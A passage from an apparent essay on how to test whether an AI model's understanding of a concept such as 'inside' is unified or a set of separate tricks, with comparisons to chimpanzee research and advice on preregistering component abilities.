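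Queloz and Beckmann, among others, think of understanding as something that holds separate abilities together. The critic could therefore object that the same profile of scores might come from a single grasp of the concept or from five unrelated tricks. To find out which, the tester could add a sentence to the prompt saying that a loop with a gap has no inside, and show the model how this applies to spotting mistakes. If one representation of "inside" serves all the uses, the model should also stop recolouring dots in open loops, including when the task is given in text or with renamed symbols. If it improves only at spotting mistakes, the abilities are probably more separate. Similar work on chimpanzees is needed to distinguish between Kaminski and colleagues' three explanations for why the animals' success with knowledge does not extend to false beliefs.

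Dividing an ability into parts also makes it easier to protect a favourite conclusion. An enthusiast can blame every failure on a separate, minor skill, and a sceptic can keep adding parts until the model fails one. Both should therefore list the parts before they see the results, and test people on the same parts.

If the critic means conscious experience by "understanding", she is right that no set of scores will answer her.
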